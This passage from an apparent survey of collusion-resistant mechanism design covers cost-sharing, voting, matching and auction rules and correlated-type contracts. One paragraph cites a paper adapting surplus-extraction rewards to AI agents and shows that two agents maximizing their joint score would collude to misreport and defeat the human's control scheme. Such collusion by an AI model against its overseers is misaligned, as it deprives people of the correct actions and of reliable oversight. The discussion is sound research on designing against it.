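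*Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) extends these bounds. When costs are submodular and an efficient outcome would serve k people, a Moulin mechanism with Shapley shares loses at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the cost of serving them. This factor grows roughly like the logarithm of k. The worst case is a single facility with a fixed cost. If the cost instead grows with the square root of the number of users, the largest loss is roughly equal to the cost, even for very large groups.

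Losses can grow faster when the designer must also decide which links of a network to build, because costs may then not be submodular. Roughgarden and Sundararajan study a mechanism for this problem that always covers its costs and collects at most twice the cheapest possible cost. Its largest loss, relative to cost, grows with the square of log k. They prove that no Moulin mechanism can improve on that rate if it covers its costs and keeps its charges within a constant multiple of them.

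These bounds compare the loss with the cost because no mechanism of this kind can guarantee any fixed fraction of the achievable net value. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite a proof by Feigenbaum and colleagues that any individually truthful mechanism that covers its costs and overcharges by no more than some fixed factor will sometimes serve nobody when serving people would be worthwhile. The guarantee is more useful when the benefits clearly exceed the cost. If three people value the workshop at 36 or more in total, the achievable net value is at least 24 and the loss is at most 10, so the mechanism delivers at least 58 per cent of what is achievable.

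A sponsor can reduce the risk of turning away a worthwhile project by paying part of the cost. If the sponsor pays half, Ana, Ben and Carla are each asked to pay 2, and they accept. But the subsidy can also open a workshop that isn't worth its cost, for example if each of them values it at only 2. To balance the two kinds of error, Roughgarden and Sundararajan add the cost of serving people to the value that excluded people miss. With Shapley shares that cover the full cost, this sum can exceed its minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of users. A well-chosen subsidy reduces the growth to the square root of that logarithm, and no Moulin mechanism does better, however little of the cost it recovers.

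Subsidies also make collusion more harmful. Suppose the three values are 4, 2 and 1, and the sponsor again pays half. The person with a value of 1 refuses the first price of 2, and the procedure ends with no workshop. If the person with a value of 4 pays that person 1.50 to accept, both gain. The workshop then opens at a cost of 12, although it is worth only 7 to its users.

### Offers in a fixed order

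A seller can also meet the strong standard by approaching buyers one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand. Each buyer accepts or refuses a price, and the seller may use the earlier answers to set later prices. Goldberg and Hartline prove that no coalition can profit without hurting one of its members. The first member to answer falsely faces the same price as under honesty, so that member either refuses a worthwhile purchase or makes a bad one. (A buyer whose value exactly equals the price is an exception, since either answer costs them nothing.)

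A seller who can learn from earlier buyers can make much more profit than posted prices guarantee. Goldberg and Hartline cite a method by Blum and colleagues that makes offers to buyers one at a time. Its profit falls short of the profit from the best single price by at most a chosen percentage plus an amount that does not grow with the number of buyers. That amount can be large when buyers' values vary widely, so the method suits a seller with many buyers.

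### Choosing a point on a scale

Some group decisions involve no payments. Suppose five colleagues must agree on an office temperature, and their favourites are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 24 degrees. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The median rule, used to place the bus stop in the previous section, picks the middle favourite, 20 degrees. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black first showed in 1948 that this rule is individually truthful.

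The average of the five reports is also 20, but averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate. The colleague who prefers 24 could report 29 and raise the average to 21. Under the median rule, the same lie has no effect, because 24 is already above the median.

Coalitions do no better than individuals by misreporting. To raise the median above 20, someone whose favourite is 20 or lower must report a number above 20. The temperature then ends up further above that person's favourite, which leaves them worse off. The same reasoning applies to lowering the median, so any joint misreport that changes the outcome hurts at least one person who misreported. The rule is therefore strongly group-strategyproof, although a bribe to the person in the middle can still change the outcome.

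Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which each agent reports only a favourite. The designer can move the result away from the middle voter's favourite by adding fixed votes to the agents' reports and taking the median of them all. An employer who wants to save fuel, for example, could add two votes for 18 degrees, which would lower the result from 20 to 18. The argument about coalitions still holds, because the added votes never change.

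### Trading items and assigning places

Top trading cycles is a procedure for reallocating items that people already own, such as offices. Each person points to the owner of the item they like best, possibly themselves. Since everyone points to someone, at least one loop must form. The people in each loop take the items they chose and leave. Those who remain choose again among the remaining items, until everyone has left.

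For example, Ana wants Ben's office, Ben wants Carla's, and both Carla and Dan want Ana's. Ana, Ben and Carla form a loop and get their first choices, while Dan keeps his own office. Dan could get Ana's office if Carla asked for his instead, but Carla would lose her first choice.

The procedure is strongly group-strategyproof when nobody is indifferent between two items. People who trade in the first round get their favourites, so any lie that changes what they receive hurts them. If no liar is hurt, the first-round trades therefore still happen. Second-round traders then choose from the same items as before, so the same argument applies to them and to every later round. Indifference matters because someone who likes two items equally can switch between them to help a friend. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility result, mentioned in the previous section, concerns preferences of this kind.

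Deferred acceptance assigns students to schools. Each student applies to their favourite school, which provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to the number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school may drop someone it was keeping in favour of a new applicant with higher priority. The assignment becomes final when there are no more rejections. The procedure is only weakly group-strategyproof for the students, who make the applications. No group of students can all get better schools by lying about their preferences, but a student may be able to lie in a way that gets others better schools and leaves their own unchanged.

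Suppose North, South and East each have one place. Ana's first choice is South and her second is North. Ben's first choice is North and his second is South. Carla's first choice is North and her second is East. North ranks Ana first, then Carla, then Ben, and South ranks Ben above Ana.

If everyone is honest, North keeps Carla and rejects Ben. Ben applies to South, which drops Ana. Ana applies to North, which drops Carla, and Carla goes to East. Carla's application to North doesn't help her, and it keeps Ana and Ben from getting their first choices. If she instead claims that East is her favourite, Ana gets South, Ben gets North, and Carla still gets East. A designer who chooses this procedure must accept that students may lie to help their friends, although this lie leaves no student worse off.

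There is less protection against manipulation by schools, because even one school acting alone can sometimes gain. Suppose there are two students and two schools with one place each. The students prefer different schools, and each school prefers the student who prefers the other school. If everyone is honest, both students get their first choice. But if one school rejects its first applicant, that student applies to the other school, which drops the student it was keeping. The dropped student then applies to the first school, which gets the student it prefers.

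### When individual truthfulness is enough

In some settings, a designer who has ruled out profitable lies by individuals has also ruled them out for groups. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions on the agents' possible preferences under which this holds for every rule the designer might choose. The key condition in the working-paper version, *Individual versus group strategy proofedness*, is "sequential inclusion", which concerns how different agents' preferences fit together. When preferences are single-peaked, as in the choice of a temperature, the designer needs to check only for profitable lies by individuals.

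Individual truthfulness is also enough when a rule can produce at most three outcomes. In a majority vote between two options, for example, everyone who wants to change the result has already voted for the other option. The pivotal mechanism also decides a yes-or-no question, but this result does not make it safe because each combination of taxes counts as a separate outcome, giving it far more than three.

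When a group votes separately on several questions, some members can gain by trading votes. Suppose three residents vote on three projects, and each resident gains 3 from a different project and loses 1 from each of the other two. Majority voting on each project is individually truthful as long as a resident's opinion of one project doesn't depend on what happens to the others. If everyone votes honestly, all three projects fail by two votes to one. But if two residents agree to vote for each other's projects, both projects pass without any money changing hands. Each of the two gains 3 − 1 = 2, and the third resident loses 2.

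## Mechanisms for agents who can pay one another

When colluders can share their gains, they can compensate a member who loses from a lie, so the designer can no longer rely on that loss to prevent it. The problem is harder if the designer has no reliable estimate of how agents' values are distributed, because such an estimate makes other contracts possible, which the next section covers. Without one, the designer can ignore the reports when setting prices, blur them before using them, ask agents who their partners are, or get that information from another source.

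### Posting prices without knowing the values

Posted prices are the only fully safe choice when each agent has one private value, but the designer still has to choose the price. The seller in the earlier example has unlimited copies of a digital good and knows only that each buyer's value lies between 1 and 1,000. At a price of 1, the seller sells to everyone but may collect only 1 each from buyers who would have paid 1,000, while at a price of 1,000 the seller may sell nothing.

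The seller can hedge by drawing the price at random, for instance from the ten prices 1, 2, 4, …, 512 with equal probability. A buyer with a value of 100 accepts any price up to 64, so the seller earns an average of (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64)/10 = 12.7 from that buyer. If values are whole numbers, the seller's expected revenue is at least a tenth of what the good is worth to the buyers.

Goldberg and Hartline prove that no choice of posted prices can guarantee this seller much more. In their proof, all buyers have the same random value V, which is at least v with probability 1/v for every v from 1 to the highest possible value, h. Any price p in that range then sells with probability 1/p and earns p × 1/p = 1 per buyer on average. A seller who could see V before setting the price would charge V and earn 1 + ln h per buyer on average. So for at least one value of V, the posted price earns no more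 than 1/(1 + ln h) of what the informed seller earns. Goldberg and Hartline state the limit in the slightly looser form 1/ln h, which gives the earlier figure of about a seventh.

| Highest value ÷ lowest value | Largest share of the best single price's profit that a posted price can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% |

A seller can reach these limits by charging the lowest price with probability 1/(1 + ln h) and otherwise drawing a price at random from the whole range, with the price equally likely to fall in any interval from p to 2p within that range.

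The seller can draw one price for everyone or a separate price for each buyer. If 1,000 buyers each value the good at 100, a single draw from the ten prices earns the seller nothing three times in ten. Separate draws almost always raise close to 12,700. But because buyers then face different prices, separate draws resist collusion only if buyers can't transfer the good.

Adding buyers doesn't improve the guarantee, because the proof works for any number of them. A posted price can't depend on the buyers' reports, even if there are a million of them and the seller could use them to work out almost exactly what to charge. The seller has to learn about values from other sources, such as sales to other people. If the same buyers return each year, they may refuse a good offer now to lower next year's price.

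Posted prices therefore suit a designer who can narrow the range of values, or who fears that nearly all the agents belong to one coalition. They also suit a designer who cares about total value but not revenue and can make copies of the good at no cost. A price of zero then gives everyone the good, so the designer doesn't need to know the values.

### Setting prices from rounded counts

A seller with many buyers can use their reports and still leave a small coalition little to gain. Goldberg and Hartline's auction for a good in unlimited supply does this with a *consensus estimate*. It reduces the reports to a few numbers that a small coalition can change only slightly, then rounds those numbers so that small changes usually disappear.

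1. The seller lists possible prices, each α times the one below it.
2. For each price, the seller counts the reports that are at least that high.
3. The seller draws a number y at random between 0 and 1 and rounds every count down to the nearest number of the form c^(j + y), where j is a whole number and c is a constant chosen beforehand. With c = 2, each point on this grid is twice the one before it, and y shifts the whole grid.
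4. The seller multiplies each price by its rounded count, picks the price with the highest product, and charges it to everyone who reported at least that much.

Suppose 1,000 buyers have values between $15 and $22, and the list of prices includes $10 and $15. Ten of the buyers form a coalition and report $10, hoping to bring the price down from $15 to $10.

If y is 0.5, the grid includes 362, 724 and 1,448. When everyone reports honestly, the count at $15 is 1,000, which rounds down to 724. When the ten colluders lie, the count falls to 990, which also rounds down to 724. The price stays at $15, and the colluders miss a purchase they wanted.

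If y is 0.96, the grid includes 498, 996 and 1,992. The honest count rounds down to 996, but 990 rounds down to 498, so the product for $15 is 498 × 15 = $7,470. The count at $10 is still 1,000, which rounds down to 996 and gives $9,960. The price therefore falls to $10, each colluder gains $5, and the seller's revenue drops from $15,000 to $10,000.

The lie works only if a grid point lands between 990 and 1,000. Grid points are one unit apart on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and the random shift makes every position on that scale equally likely. The chance is therefore log₂(1,000/990), or about 1.4 per cent.

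Goldberg and Hartline's lemma gives a more cautious figure. If n reports are at or above a price, the chance that t colluders cannot change the rounded count at that price is at least

1 − log_c[(n + t)/(n − t)]

With n = 1,000, t = 10 and c = 2, this is 1 − log₂(1,010/990), or 97.1 per cent. The lemma covers coalitions that would add reports above the price as well as those that would remove them, so it allows for counts between 990 and 1,010. The coalition in the example can only remove reports, which halves the risk.

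The colluders also have to lie before they know whether the grid will make lying profitable. A member with a value of $16 gains $5 in 1.4 per cent of cases and loses a $1 benefit in the rest, so the lie costs that member about 91 cents on average. Only members with values below about $15.07 expect to gain. If somebody leaked y, the coalition could choose to lie only when it was profitable, but that would still be just 1.4 per cent of sales.

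A coalition may also look for a weak point at other prices. Goldberg and Hartline therefore add up the risk over all the prices that could matter. The total stays small because a low price can beat a high one only if many more buyers accept it, and ten people matter less in a larger count. Let m be the number of reports at the highest price that the rule might choose, minus t. The chance that no coalition of up to t buyers can profit is then at least

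1 + log_c[1 − (2ct/m) × α/(α − 1)]

The table applies this formula to coalitions of ten with c = 2. The seller's profit is always at least 1/(cα) of the profit from the best single price, because rounding the counts can reduce profit by at most a factor of c and the gaps between prices can reduce it by at most a factor of α.

| Reports at the highest price | Ratio between prices | Guaranteed share of the best single price's profit | Chance that no coalition of ten can gain |
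|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1/4 | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1/3 | At least 81% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1/4 | At least 88% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1/3 | At least 98% |

The profit guarantee does not depend on how widely values vary, which is the main advantage over posted prices. With values between 1 and 1,000, a seller can guarantee a third of the profit from the best single price, compared with 13 per cent under posted prices. The 1.4 per cent risk in the example suggests that the figures in the last column are cautious.

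The auction gives poor protection when the best price would sell to only a few people. If one more buyer valued the good at a million dollars, the rule would charge about a million, and that buyer alone could bring the price down to $15 by reporting $15. Goldberg and Hartline therefore let the seller consider only prices with a rounded count of at least ℓ. The chance that a coalition can profit is then at most proportional to t/ℓ, but the seller can no longer sell to the one rich buyer at a high price.

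The same approach works for other decisions if the designer can find a summary of the reports that a few agents can't change much, and a decision rule that works well with approximate figures. A count is suitable because ten people can change it by at most ten. A sum of reported values is suitable only if the reports have a limit, since otherwise one person can report an enormous number.

Goldberg and Hartline use this approach to sell k identical items to buyers who want one each. The seller puts each bidder in a sample with probability 1/k and takes the highest bid in the sample as the price. The seller then counts the bids at or above that price and rounds the count up on a randomly shifted grid. If the rounded count is at most k, everyone can buy at that price. Otherwise, the seller offers the price to each bidder with probability k divided by twice the rounded count, so on average at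 most half the items sell. If more than k bidders accept, which is rare, the seller runs an ordinary VCG auction instead.

A coalition can gain only if one of its members lands in the sample, the grid is badly placed, or too many people accept. With 1,000 items and ten colluders, the probability that any of these happens is at most about 7 per cent. In the worst case, the mechanism guarantees only about 1/32 of the maximum total value. Posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed fraction, but few sellers would accept such a low guarantee unless they feared much worse from collusion. Because only some bidders get an offer, colluders who can pass items to one another can also gain by accepting offers for each other. In the unlimited-supply auction, everyone faces the same price, so passing copies on brings no benefit.

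Rounded counts suit a seller who has thousands of buyers and faces coalitions of at most a few dozen. Fake accounts are the most obvious threat, because one person with 500 accounts counts as a coalition of 500.

### Asking agents to name their coalition

The auction by Chen and Micali mentioned earlier, in which bidders name their coalition as well as their value, gives identical items to the people who value them most, which neither approach so far does. Answering honestly is best for each coalition whatever the other coalitions do. Members may pay one another and coordinate perfectly, there may be any number of coalitions, and the seller doesn't need to know any of them beforehand. The auction is also "coalitionally rational", which implies that bidders acting alone don't lose by taking part.

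The auction also prevents the losses that Chen and Micali trace to colluders' mistaken beliefs, because a coalition that always does best by telling the truth doesn't have to guess what outsiders will bid. Such losses can occur in a VCG auction. Suppose one sells two identical items at the third-highest bid, and two ring members value an item at 100 and 90. They expect two outsiders to bid 89 and 1. Honest bids would win both items at a price of 89, for a total payoff of 12. If the second member instead bids 0, the ring expects to win one item at a price of 1 and make 99. But if both outsiders actually value an item at 1, the second item goes to an outsider who values it at 1 instead of the member who values it at 90. Total value falls from 190 to 101, and the ring makes 99 instead of the 188 it would have made by bidding honestly.

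The impossibility results of Green and Laffont and of Schummer don't apply when agents also report whom they are colluding with. If agents report only their values, two people send the same honest reports whether or not they are colluding. One set of payments must then make honesty best both for each person alone and for the pair, which no efficient rule can do. Reports of collusion let the seller distinguish a pair from two independent bidders and use a different payment rule for each case.

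Asking agents whether they belong to a coalition is not enough, because a coalition may do better by hiding. In the auction with values of 100, 80 and 30, a ring of the first two bidders loses nothing by revealing itself, because it pays 30 either way. But the two small bidders in the earlier auction of two different items would no longer win for free if they revealed their coalition, so they would rather hide it.

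Chen and Micali need to assume that the seller knows an upper limit on bidders' values and can impose heavy fines. The limit on values also caps what a coalition can gain by lying, so the seller can set a fine larger than any possible gain. But a seller who doesn't know the limit may set the fine too low, and a large fine is useless against a bidder who can't pay it.

Deckelbaum and Micali do without both assumptions for identical items. They also let bidders send any kind of message, not only a value and a list of partners. Even with this freedom, they show that for combinations of different items, no mechanism can both give every coalition a reply that is always best and guarantee an efficient outcome. This holds even with a known maximum value or heavy fines.

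The two small bidders illustrate the difficulty but do not prove it. When they pretend to be strangers and report 10 each, the seller cannot tell them apart from two independent bidders who value the items at 10, so any penalty for those reports would also fall on the honest pair. Deckelbaum and Micali's result does not rule out mechanisms that only come close to efficiency, or mechanisms for sales in which the seller can exclude some kinds of values.

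This approach suits a seller of identical items whose main concern is that the items go to the right people. It does not recover the revenue that a ring would have taken, as the ring that pays 30 shows. Chen and Micali also want every colluding bidder to reveal "with whom he is colluding", but collusion among bidders is a crime in many countries. The guarantee that bidders do best by being honest covers only money and items from the auction, so a ring that fears prosecution may still hide. The seller may need to arrange an amnesty first.

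### Using outside information about who colludes

A seller may already have evidence of who is colluding, from an earlier investigation or from past bids. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva and Aswani, 2025) uses this evidence in an auction of identical items for bidders who each want one. The design is an early version of the one by Kudva, Dowling and Aswani mentioned in an earlier section. It assumes that a detector has sorted the bidders into honest ones and colluders without error. As in the later version, colluders can pass items to one another.

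The seller has r items and decides before seeing any bids to reserve k of them for the honest bidders. The seller uses the VCG mechanism to sell those k items to the honest bidders at their highest losing bid, then offers the other r − k items to the colluders at the same price and draws lots if more than r − k accept.

Honest bidders have no reason to lie, because they face an ordinary VCG auction. Colluders face a price that their own bids cannot change, and they can't gain by falsely accepting it, because the leftover items are reserved for their group. If enough members want the items at that price, the coalition gets them all anyway. Otherwise, a false acceptance buys an item for more than it is worth to any member without one. If the seller instead drew lots among all the bidders, colluders could gain by overbidding, as in the earlier posted-price lottery.

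Kudva and Aswani give an example with three items and five bidders, whose values are 1, 70, 101, 102 and 103. In an ordinary VCG auction with honest bids, the top three bidders each win an item and pay 70. The bidders with values of 101 and 103 can collude by having the 101 bidder bid 0, which lowers the price to 1. This raises the pair's total payoff from 64 to 102 but reduces the total value to the winners from 306 to 275.

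The next table shows the results of the hybrid auction for the same bidders. The results depend heavily on how many items the seller reserves for the honest group.

| Items reserved for honest bidders | Price | Values of the winners | Total value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 103 | 103 | 102 |
| 1 | 70 | 101, 102, 103 | 306 | 210 |
| 2 | 1 | 70, 102, 103 | 275 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 70, 102 | 173 | 0 |

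Reserving one item gives the same result as honest bidding in an ordinary VCG auction, and reserving two gives the same result as the collusion. Reserving none sets the price so high that two items go unsold.

The seller can't pick the best row from the bids, because the choice would then depend on the reports. Kudva and Aswani instead choose the k with the highest expected total value, which again requires a prior. They assume that all values are independent draws from the same distribution. If the seller knows this distribution, the expected total value is at least what a VCG auction among the honest bidders alone would achieve, because the seller could always reserve everything for the honest group.

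Revenue is also at least as high as that benchmark whenever all the leftover items sell, because reserving fewer items never lowers the price. Suppose there are two items, three honest bidders and two colluders, and the seller reserves one item. The other item goes unsold only if the two highest values both belong to honest bidders, which happens with probability 3/10 whatever the distribution of values.

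A seller who doesn't know the distribution of bidders' values can choose k using rough bounds on it. Let Q(x) be the value that a fraction x of bidders fall below. Kudva and Aswani require constants L and U such that Q(x) always lies between Lx and Ux. The guarantees for both total value and revenue then hold only with the probability that the leftover items sell. The bounds on Q require the lowest possible value to be zero, so they fail for a good that everyone values at 50 or more, unless the seller knows that minimum and subtracts it.

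Kudva and Aswani also prove that an ordinary VCG auction with colluders does at least as well, in both total value and revenue, as one that excludes them. Ignoring the collusion therefore meets the same benchmark, so the hybrid auction's guarantees don't show that it is better. The main evidence for the hybrid auction comes from simulations with ten items, 10 or 100 colluders and up to 50 honest bidders. It beat the auction that excluded colluders, and it came close to the results of fully honest bidding as the number of honest bidders grew. When there were enough colluders to buy all the leftover items, it also beat the ordinary VCG auction with collusion. With fewer colluders, some items could go unsold.

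The hybrid auction therefore suits a seller who faces a large ring and has solid evidence of who belongs to it. Missing even one member can make collusion profitable again. Suppose the seller in the example reserves one item but labels the colluder with a value of 101 as honest. If that colluder bids truthfully, the price is 101 and the partner with a value of 103 makes a profit of 2. If the colluder bids 0, the price falls to 70 and the partner's profit rises to 33. The colluder loses no profit by bidding 0, because a truthful bid would have lost to the bidder with a value of 102 anyway.

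The labels must also come from outside the current auction, or bidders will change their bids to avoid suspicion. The design assumes, too, that all the colluders belong to one coalition. Two rival rings would have to share the leftover items by lottery, and each could improve its chances by having members accept a price they would otherwise refuse.

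## Contracts that use distrust inside the coalition

A designer who knows how agents' types are distributed can write contracts that depend on what each agent expects the others to report. Coalition members who don't know one another's types face a problem like the designer's, because they must get honest answers from each other before they can choose the right lie. Crémer found that this ignorance protects some Groves mechanisms against collusion by pairs of agents, and a designer can also write a contract that relies on it. But the contract that uses the distribution most fully against individual agents is very easy for a coalition to exploit.

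### Side bets on other agents' reports

Suppose a seller offers one unit of a good to each of two buyers. Each buyer values a unit at 20 or 10 with equal chance, and the two values match with probability 0.8, perhaps because both depend on the same market. Both buyers always buy at a posted price of 10, and each buys half the time at a price of 20. Either way, the seller earns an average of 10 per buyer, although buyers value a unit at 15 on average.

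To get the rest, the seller can ask each buyer to report their value and charge them that amount. Buyers with high values would then report low ones, so the seller attaches a bet to every low report. The buyer wins 10 if the other buyer also reports low and loses 40 otherwise.

An honest low type breaks even on the bet on average, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. A high type who reports low saves 10 on the price but loses an average of 30 on the bet (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30), because the other buyer is probably high too. Lying therefore costs a net 20 on average. Honest buyers have an average payoff of zero, and the seller earns 15 per buyer.

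*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) establishes exactly when a seller can earn as much as if they knew every bidder's value. The method needs bets that are fair to an honest bidder and bad for a liar, and such bets exist when different types hold different beliefs about the other bidders. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows how much depends on bidders' beliefs revealing their own values. If some buyers valued a unit at 20 but had the same beliefs as low types, the bet would be fair to them too, and they would report low to save 10.

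In this example, honesty is best only if the other buyer is honest too. The seller can remove that condition by charging each buyer 10 plus an entry fee that depends on the other buyer's report. The fee is 13.33 if the other reports high and −3.33 if the other reports low. The expected fee is 10 for a high type and 0 for a low type, so the seller again earns 15 per buyer. A buyer's report doesn't affect their own payment, so no buyer can gain by lying alone, whatever the other reports.

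Both contracts fail under collusion. Under the bets, two high types who both report low each pay 10 for the unit and win 10, so each gains 20. The pair does best by always reporting low, whatever their types, and the seller then gives both units away. The buyers can do this without side payments or knowing each other's types. They don't even need to trust each other, because a buyer whose partner reports low is certain to win the bet by also reporting low. Under the entry fees, each buyer can turn the other's fee of 13.33 into a payment of 3.33 at no cost to themselves.

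The bets of 10 and 40 are larger than necessary. If the values match with probability q, the smallest bet that keeps high types honest pays 10(1 − q)/(2q − 1) when won and costs 10q/(2q − 1) when lost. As the correlation weakens, the stakes and the reward for colluding both grow quickly.

| Chance that values match | Smallest winning payment | Smallest losing payment | Gain to each of two high types who both report low |
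|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.51 | 245 | 255 | 255 |
| 0.501 | 2,495 | 2,505 | 2,505 |

Few buyers would risk 255 on a good worth at most 20 to them. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the seller can no longer take the whole surplus if bidders are risk averse or have limits on what they can lose. The seller must also know the distribution well. If the values match with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, an honest low type loses 5 on average from the original bet and won't take part.

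The limits on money may matter less when the agents are AI systems and the payments are training rewards, which a designer can make as large as they like. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adapts Crémer and McLean's method to this case. In its example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both agents are type H in state 1, while in state 0 one of them, chosen at random, is type L. A human wants both to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. The rewards cancel that preference and score each agent's report against the other's. A type L agent expects a score of 1 for honesty and 7/9 for claiming to be H, so it has no reason to lie alone. But the lie would raise its partner's score from 1/9 to 7/9. Two agents that maximized their combined score would therefore always report H, and the human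 would get the wrong actions half the time. Larger rewards would not help, because they increase the gain from colluding in the same proportion as the loss from lying alone.

### The coalition's own incentive problem

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort asked how a designer should change the contract if the agents may collude. Their *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) covers agents whose types are independent. Their *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) extends the analysis to two agents whose types are positively correlated. In that paper's model, a government decides how much of a public good to supply. Raising money elsewhere is costly, so it wants the agents to pay for what they value.

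Collusion in their model works as follows.

1. The agents learn their own types and agree to take part in the government's contract.
2. An outsider, called the third party, proposes a side contract. It lists the reports to send to the government and the side payments to make for each combination of types.
3. If both agents accept, they tell the third party their types and follow the side contract. If either refuses, each reports to the government separately.

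The third party wants to maximize the agents' total payoff but cannot check their types. The side contract must therefore give each agent a reason to be honest with the third party when the other agent is honest, and it must leave each type at least as well off as refusing would. The banker in Graham and Marshall's knockout plays a similar role but only has to break even on average, whereas these side payments must add up to zero every time. Laffont and Martimort assume that the agents keep to the side contract even though no court would enforce it. This assumption stands in for the repeated dealings that sustain real collusion, and it gives the coalition the best possible chance of colluding successfully.

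The collusion-proofness principle makes it unnecessary to search through every contract and every response to it, which would be hopeless. It states that if a designer can achieve an outcome with a contract that the agents then manipulate, the designer can also achieve it with a contract that leaves the third party nothing worthwhile to propose. To prove this, suppose the agents respond to some contract with their best side contract. The designer can write a new contract that automatically makes the same changes to the reports and the same side payments. If a further side contract could improve on this, the third party would already have proposed the two side contracts as one.

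Collusion can still hurt the designer when the principle holds. The two buyers who always report low get their units for free, and the equivalent collusion-proof contract gives the units away. The designer can use the principle to narrow the search for the best contract, but that contract may still be much worse than the best one with honest agents.

The principle also assumes that refusing the side contract reveals nothing about an agent's type, and that the government asks only about types. If the government also asked about the side contract, as bidders in Chen and Micali's auction are asked about their coalition, the third party could manipulate those answers too. Laffont and Martimort rule out such questions to avoid an endless series of moves and countermoves.

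### What collusion costs at different levels of correlation

Suppose each unit of the public good is worth 20 to a high type and 10 to a low type, and both types are equally likely. Supplying x units costs x²/2, so the efficient supply equals the sum of the two agents' values per unit, which is 40 for two high types, 30 for a mixed pair and 20 for two low types. Every unit of money the government raises elsewhere costs society 1.25.

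If the agents cannot collude, any positive correlation lets the government use side bets to supply the efficient amounts and leave the agents with average payoffs of zero. If they can collude, two high types would like to claim that one of them is low, and a mixed pair would like to claim that both are low. The government has to shrink the bets to prevent this, which leaves high types with a positive payoff. It then supplies less when an agent reports low, to make a low report less attractive to high types. Two high types still get the efficient supply of 40.

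The table applies Laffont and Martimort's formulas to this example.

| Chance that types match | Supply to mixed and low pairs without collusion | Supply to mixed and low pairs with collusion | High type's expected payoff with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 28 and 16 | 28 and 16 | 220 |
| 0.51 | 30 and 20 | 27.9 and 16.1 | 221 |
| 0.60 | 30 and 20 | 27.3 and 16.9 | 225 |
| 0.99 | 30 and 20 | 0 and almost 20 | About 2 |

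When the types are independent, collusion costs the government nothing, as the first row shows. According to Laffont and Martimort, this requires a contract that can treat the two agents differently. Without collusion, even a slight correlation would cut a high type's payoff from 220 to zero, because the government could place enormous bets. When collusion is possible, the best contract changes only gradually as correlation rises from zero.

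When correlation is weak, collusion limits the reports in the same way as if the agents could prove their types to each other, so distrust gives the government little extra help. The best contract also doesn't guarantee honest reports. Besides the honest equilibrium, it has two others in which one agent always reports low, and the pair's total expected payoff is the same in all three.

Distrust helps much more when the types match 99 per cent of the time. Mixed pairs are then so rare that the government loses little by supplying them with nothing. It also fines the high-reporting member of a mixed pair just under 19,560. A mixed pair could escape the fine by reporting that both are low, but the third party learns that a pair is mixed only from what the members say. If the side contract had mixed pairs report that both are low, a high type with a high partner could claim to the third party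 to be low and get the good on a low type's terms.

To keep high types honest, the side contract would have to raise their average payoff by about 198. A high type meets a low partner only one time in a hundred, so the rescue is worth slightly less than 198 per high type on average, and the coalition can't finance the increase. The main contract gets close to the best result against honest agents, but only if an agent could pay a fine many times larger than the public good's highest possible value.

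### Selling the problem to the coalition

Che and Kim (2006) show in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* that the designer can do as well with collusion as without it in a much wider range of settings. They begin with a buyer who needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In an ordinary second-price auction, the supplier with the lower bid does the job and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average if both are honest. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

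In Che and Kim's alternative, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, which then pays the other supplier its bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.9, the bids are 0.6 and 0.8. The cheaper supplier does the job for 0.6 and makes 0.3, while the other keeps the remaining 0.07.

Each supplier has the same expected payoff as in the second-price auction with honest bids. But the pair's total payoff is now 2/3 minus the cost of whoever does the job. This total is largest when the cheaper supplier does it, so the pair gains nothing by rigging the bids. The buyer could get the same result by hiring a prime contractor at a fixed price of 2/3 and letting the contractor choose between the suppliers.

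The same construction works for almost any decision. For independent types and a designer who cares only about money, let Pᵢ(rᵢ) be the average amount that agent *i* pays in the original mechanism after reporting rᵢ, when the others are honest. Let P̄ᵢ be the average of this amount over the agent's possible types. With n agents, the new payment is

p̂ᵢ(r) = Pᵢ(rᵢ) − [Σ (Pⱼ(rⱼ) − P̄ⱼ)]/(n − 1), summed over the agents *j* other than *i*

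An agent's own report changes its expected payment exactly as before, so honesty is still best when the others are honest. The terms that depend on reports cancel when the payments are added up, so the total is always the sum of the averages P̄ⱼ. For example, in a two-person second-price auction with values uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v pays v²/2 on average. Under the new rule, bidders with values of 0.9 and 0.5 pay 0.447 and −0.113, a total of 1/3. If both reported 0, each would pay 1/6, and the total would still be 1/3. A designer who also cares about the decision adjusts the payments so that the sum of revenue and the decision's value to the designer stays constant.

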